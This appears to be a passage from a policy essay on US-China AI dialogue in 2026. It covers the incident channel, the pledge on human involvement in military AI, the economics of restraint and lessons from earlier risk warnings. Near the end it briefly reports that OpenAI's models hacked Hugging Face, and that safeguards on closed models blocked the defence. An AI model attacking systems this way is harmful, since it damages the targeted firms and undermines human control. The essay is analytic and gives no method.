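Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more practical strategic dialogue. CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's official account explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology.

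The next summit, in Washington in September, produced a more definite result. The White House announced that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and would create a channel for discussing incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly the same, except that China's uses the term "AI" and sets the next exchange for November, while the American one gives the date as "by November".

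Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. If each country decides for itself, it can avoid reporting anything embarrassing, much as Chinese officials withheld what they knew about COVID-19 in January 2020.

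Trump made clear that he did not want the talks to lead to limits. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) calls this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed the warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's remark was not a promise of restraint either, but as Roytburg observes, it let Beijing look responsible while Trump was claiming that China shared his hands-off approach.

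China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under the trade mechanism, since officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Huxiu reports that the talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng took part. The talks' main result was the plan for the incident channel.

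A Chinese official involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been short and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November (commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

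It is unclear whether the November session took place. The official Chinese account of that month's summit does not mention a session. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article on what the dialogue should cover next, was published on 24 November with a caption that still gave the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have published any agreed testing methods, definitions or reporting rules.

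### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

So far the evidence for this agreement comes mostly from Bessent. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and does not mention military decisions. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua nor the Reuters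 report of Bessent's interview uses that phrase.

Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An AI system that chose targets within an operation approved by a human might break the first version of the pledge but comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

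Human involvement may also achieve less than it seems to. According to a CNN report relayed by Huxiu, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, and it produced a false report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Other people had already believed the report and acted on it, and the Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, would have allowed everything that happened.

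### What the warnings caused

| Date | Act | Step | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden requires safety reports from developers | US 3 | Privacy, fraud, national security |
| November 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley declaration | US 1, China 1 | Influence over international rules |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons | US 1, China 1 | Fear of accidental war; calmer relations |
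| September 2026 | The countries start a dialogue and promise an incident channel | US 2, China 2 | Trade; fear of accidental conflict |
| November 2026 | By Bessent's account, they agree on human involvement in military decisions | US 1, China 1 | Trade; control over their own forces |

The dialogue reaches step 2 because officials have met, but the promised channel is not yet working. Step 4 would require one country to accept a limit on developing AI because the other did, and neither has clearly done so.

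The speeches to the Security Council cannot have caused the American proposal for an incident channel, because Bessent had raised it with Chinese officials a few days earlier. The warnings of the previous three years, or the companies' announcements earlier in September, could have influenced it. Altman attended the state dinner during the summit, so at least some of the people giving the warning had access to the president, though nobody has published a record of what they told him.

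Huxiu suggests that the near-clash over the cargo ship led to the channel, noting that CNN revealed the incident on 18 September and the talks began two days later. The dates are weak evidence, because the American government had presumably known about the mistake since the spring and neither government has publicly linked the incident to the talks. If the incident did matter, the cause was a near miss rather than a scientific warning.

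Trade explains much of the timing. The dialogue began inside trade negotiations, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the year's earlier summits had also produced a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, whose states had voted against many Republicans in the midterm elections. Talks about AI were an easy way to make each summit look productive. But trade does not explain why the two countries chose AI, and the warnings probably helped make "AI incidents" a topic that a treasury secretary would raise.

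### Why more restraint is difficult

Experts disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of CFCs by 1988. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, while people with good records of forecasting other events gave 0.38 percent, a gap that months of discussion hardly narrowed.

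These differences matter a lot when a country considers restraint on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each run an advanced AI programme, and that a disaster caused by either would do 1,000 units of harm to each state. A state that stops alone loses 50 units by falling behind.

| Chance that one programme causes a disaster | Risk if both continue | Risk if one stops | Safety gained by stopping alone |
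|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 1% | 9.9 units |
| 5% | 9.75% | 5% | 47.5 units |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 90 units |

At a 5 percent risk of disaster, a state does slightly better by continuing. At 10 percent, it does better by stopping, even if its rival continues. More evidence could therefore change a state's decision, whereas it could not change the decisions of the two rival navies. But if falling behind means losing 300 units, no level of risk justifies stopping alone, because the safety gained by doing so peaks at 250 units. The gain shrinks at very high levels of risk because the rival would probably cause the disaster anyway. If both stop, each avoids the whole risk and neither falls behind, though they give up some of AI's benefits.

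American leaders seem to think that falling behind would be very damaging. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The race is close by at least some measures. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a scale based on users' preferences, which means users would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. But Bessent believes that Chinese chips are many years behind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

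These limits slow a rival, so they do not count as restraint. They also make it harder for China to trust American talk of safety. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology. Soviet officials were similarly suspicious of the Baruch plan in 1946. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions as a threat to the improvement in relations.

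Verification is another weakness. Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program selected a target. Outsiders have a better chance of checking how companies train the largest models, because this takes data centres full of specialised chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips occasionally save a copy of the model during training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results match the developer's records. This would require tamper-resistant chips and good records of who owns them, and it would become less useful if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

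### Whom does extinction talk serve?

Many critics think the warnings benefit the companies that give them. Talk of extinction makes a product sound very powerful, which may attract investors. It may also lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, made this argument in 2023. Roytburg raises a similar point about the testing and verification that Amodei and Altman want, which a few rich companies could most easily provide. Both men sell closed models, which customers can use but not download. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. He also has a commercial interest, since his company distributes open models.

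The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the warning is wrong. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, but CFCs did destroy ozone. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bengio is a university professor. The companies would also lose something if they really slowed down while competitors continued. Because the suspicion is reasonable, governments should rely as far as possible on assessments by scientists with no stake in the companies, and should check the companies' claims about their products, including claims of restraint.

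A different objection is that the probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that none of the three ways to estimate a risk works for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters cannot count past cases, because there have been none. They cannot calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can with an asteroid's orbit. They can only use personal judgement, and nobody can check who is good at judging an event that would happen only once.

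In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who were asked about extinction or a similar disaster from AI gave a median probability of 5 percent. Others, who were asked about the same outcome specifically from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second question covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen, so its probability should not be higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base an expensive policy on the difference between a 5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Cheaper measures, such as reporting incidents and testing models before release, need much less precise estimates. They would be worthwhile even if the chance were 1 percent, and they also help with ordinary accidents and crime. The estimates are weakest as an argument for one country to stop AI development on its own, even though that decision depends on them most.

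### Lessons for warning about AI

Scientists who assess the danger should keep that work separate from campaigns for a particular remedy. Sagan presented nuclear winter alongside a case for drastic disarmament, which made it easier for officials to dismiss the science. The 1986 ozone assessment gave rival negotiators a shared set of facts and left them to argue about policy. The International AI Safety Report takes the same approach and does not recommend specific policies. This did not win it American support in 2026, so a neutral format does not guarantee that governments will listen.

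Anyone who gives a probability should explain what it refers to and where it came from. Nobody asked the experts for their estimates during the swine flu scare of 1976, whereas estimates of AI risk are plentiful but their meaning is often unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave a median of a few percent for extinction from AI when they answered in percentages, but less than one in a million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. The results of a poll that reports only one format may therefore depend more on how the question was asked than on what the public believes.

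Warnings of extinction do not seem to distract the public from more immediate problems, although some critics fear they do. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but remained at least as worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they do not show whether leaders would change policy. Even the St Louis tooth survey, a famous public campaign, may have had little to do with a president's decision.

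The most promising argument to make to leaders is probably that an AI system nobody can control would be useless to the country that built it. Similar arguments helped limit missile defence and germ weapons. This one applies only to the risk of losing control, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner could be a very good weapon. Leaders may also believe that their own engineers will be able to control the system.

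Appeals to national rivalry are riskier, as Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter showed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that superhuman AI could be extremely dangerous, and urged the United States to get it before China. Even when Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. These concerns may be justified, but a leader can easily take them as a reason to go faster.

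After Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly, partly because they already had guidelines to build on. The equivalent for AI would be an agreed list of reportable incidents, a deadline for reporting them and the names of the officials to contact. Yuyuan Tantian suggests that the two countries start by defining a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. Abiri wants them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), an article for an American security institute.

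Contacts between scientists can prepare such measures even when governments are not ready, though the Soviet–American talks on missile defence took years to have much effect. Western and Chinese AI researchers have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has shown that these meetings influenced the agreements of 2026, but the meetings have produced specific proposals that both governments could examine.

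### Where the comparison with earlier warnings fails

AI is developing much faster than the earlier dangers did. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone panels could report every four years without missing much. AI companies release new leading models several times a year. The International AI Safety Report added two short updates in late 2025 because an annual report could not keep up. An agreement that takes nine years to negotiate, as the test ban did after Castle Bravo, might cover systems that are no longer in use by the time it is signed.

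AI also has far more uses than nuclear weapons or CFCs. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs and continue selling refrigerators, but there is no obvious substitute for a system that writes software, helps doctors and plans military operations. A general limit on its abilities would therefore affect much of the economy. Limits on particular uses would do less economic harm but be harder to check. Factories can stop releasing CFCs, but a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, whatever its government later agrees to.

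Private companies also control much of the information that governments need about AI. The American and Soviet governments, by contrast, owned their nuclear weapons and employed the people who built them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The victim was a private firm, and private firms owned the models used in the attack and the defence. A channel between Washington and Beijing can pass on news of such an incident only if a company has first told its own government.
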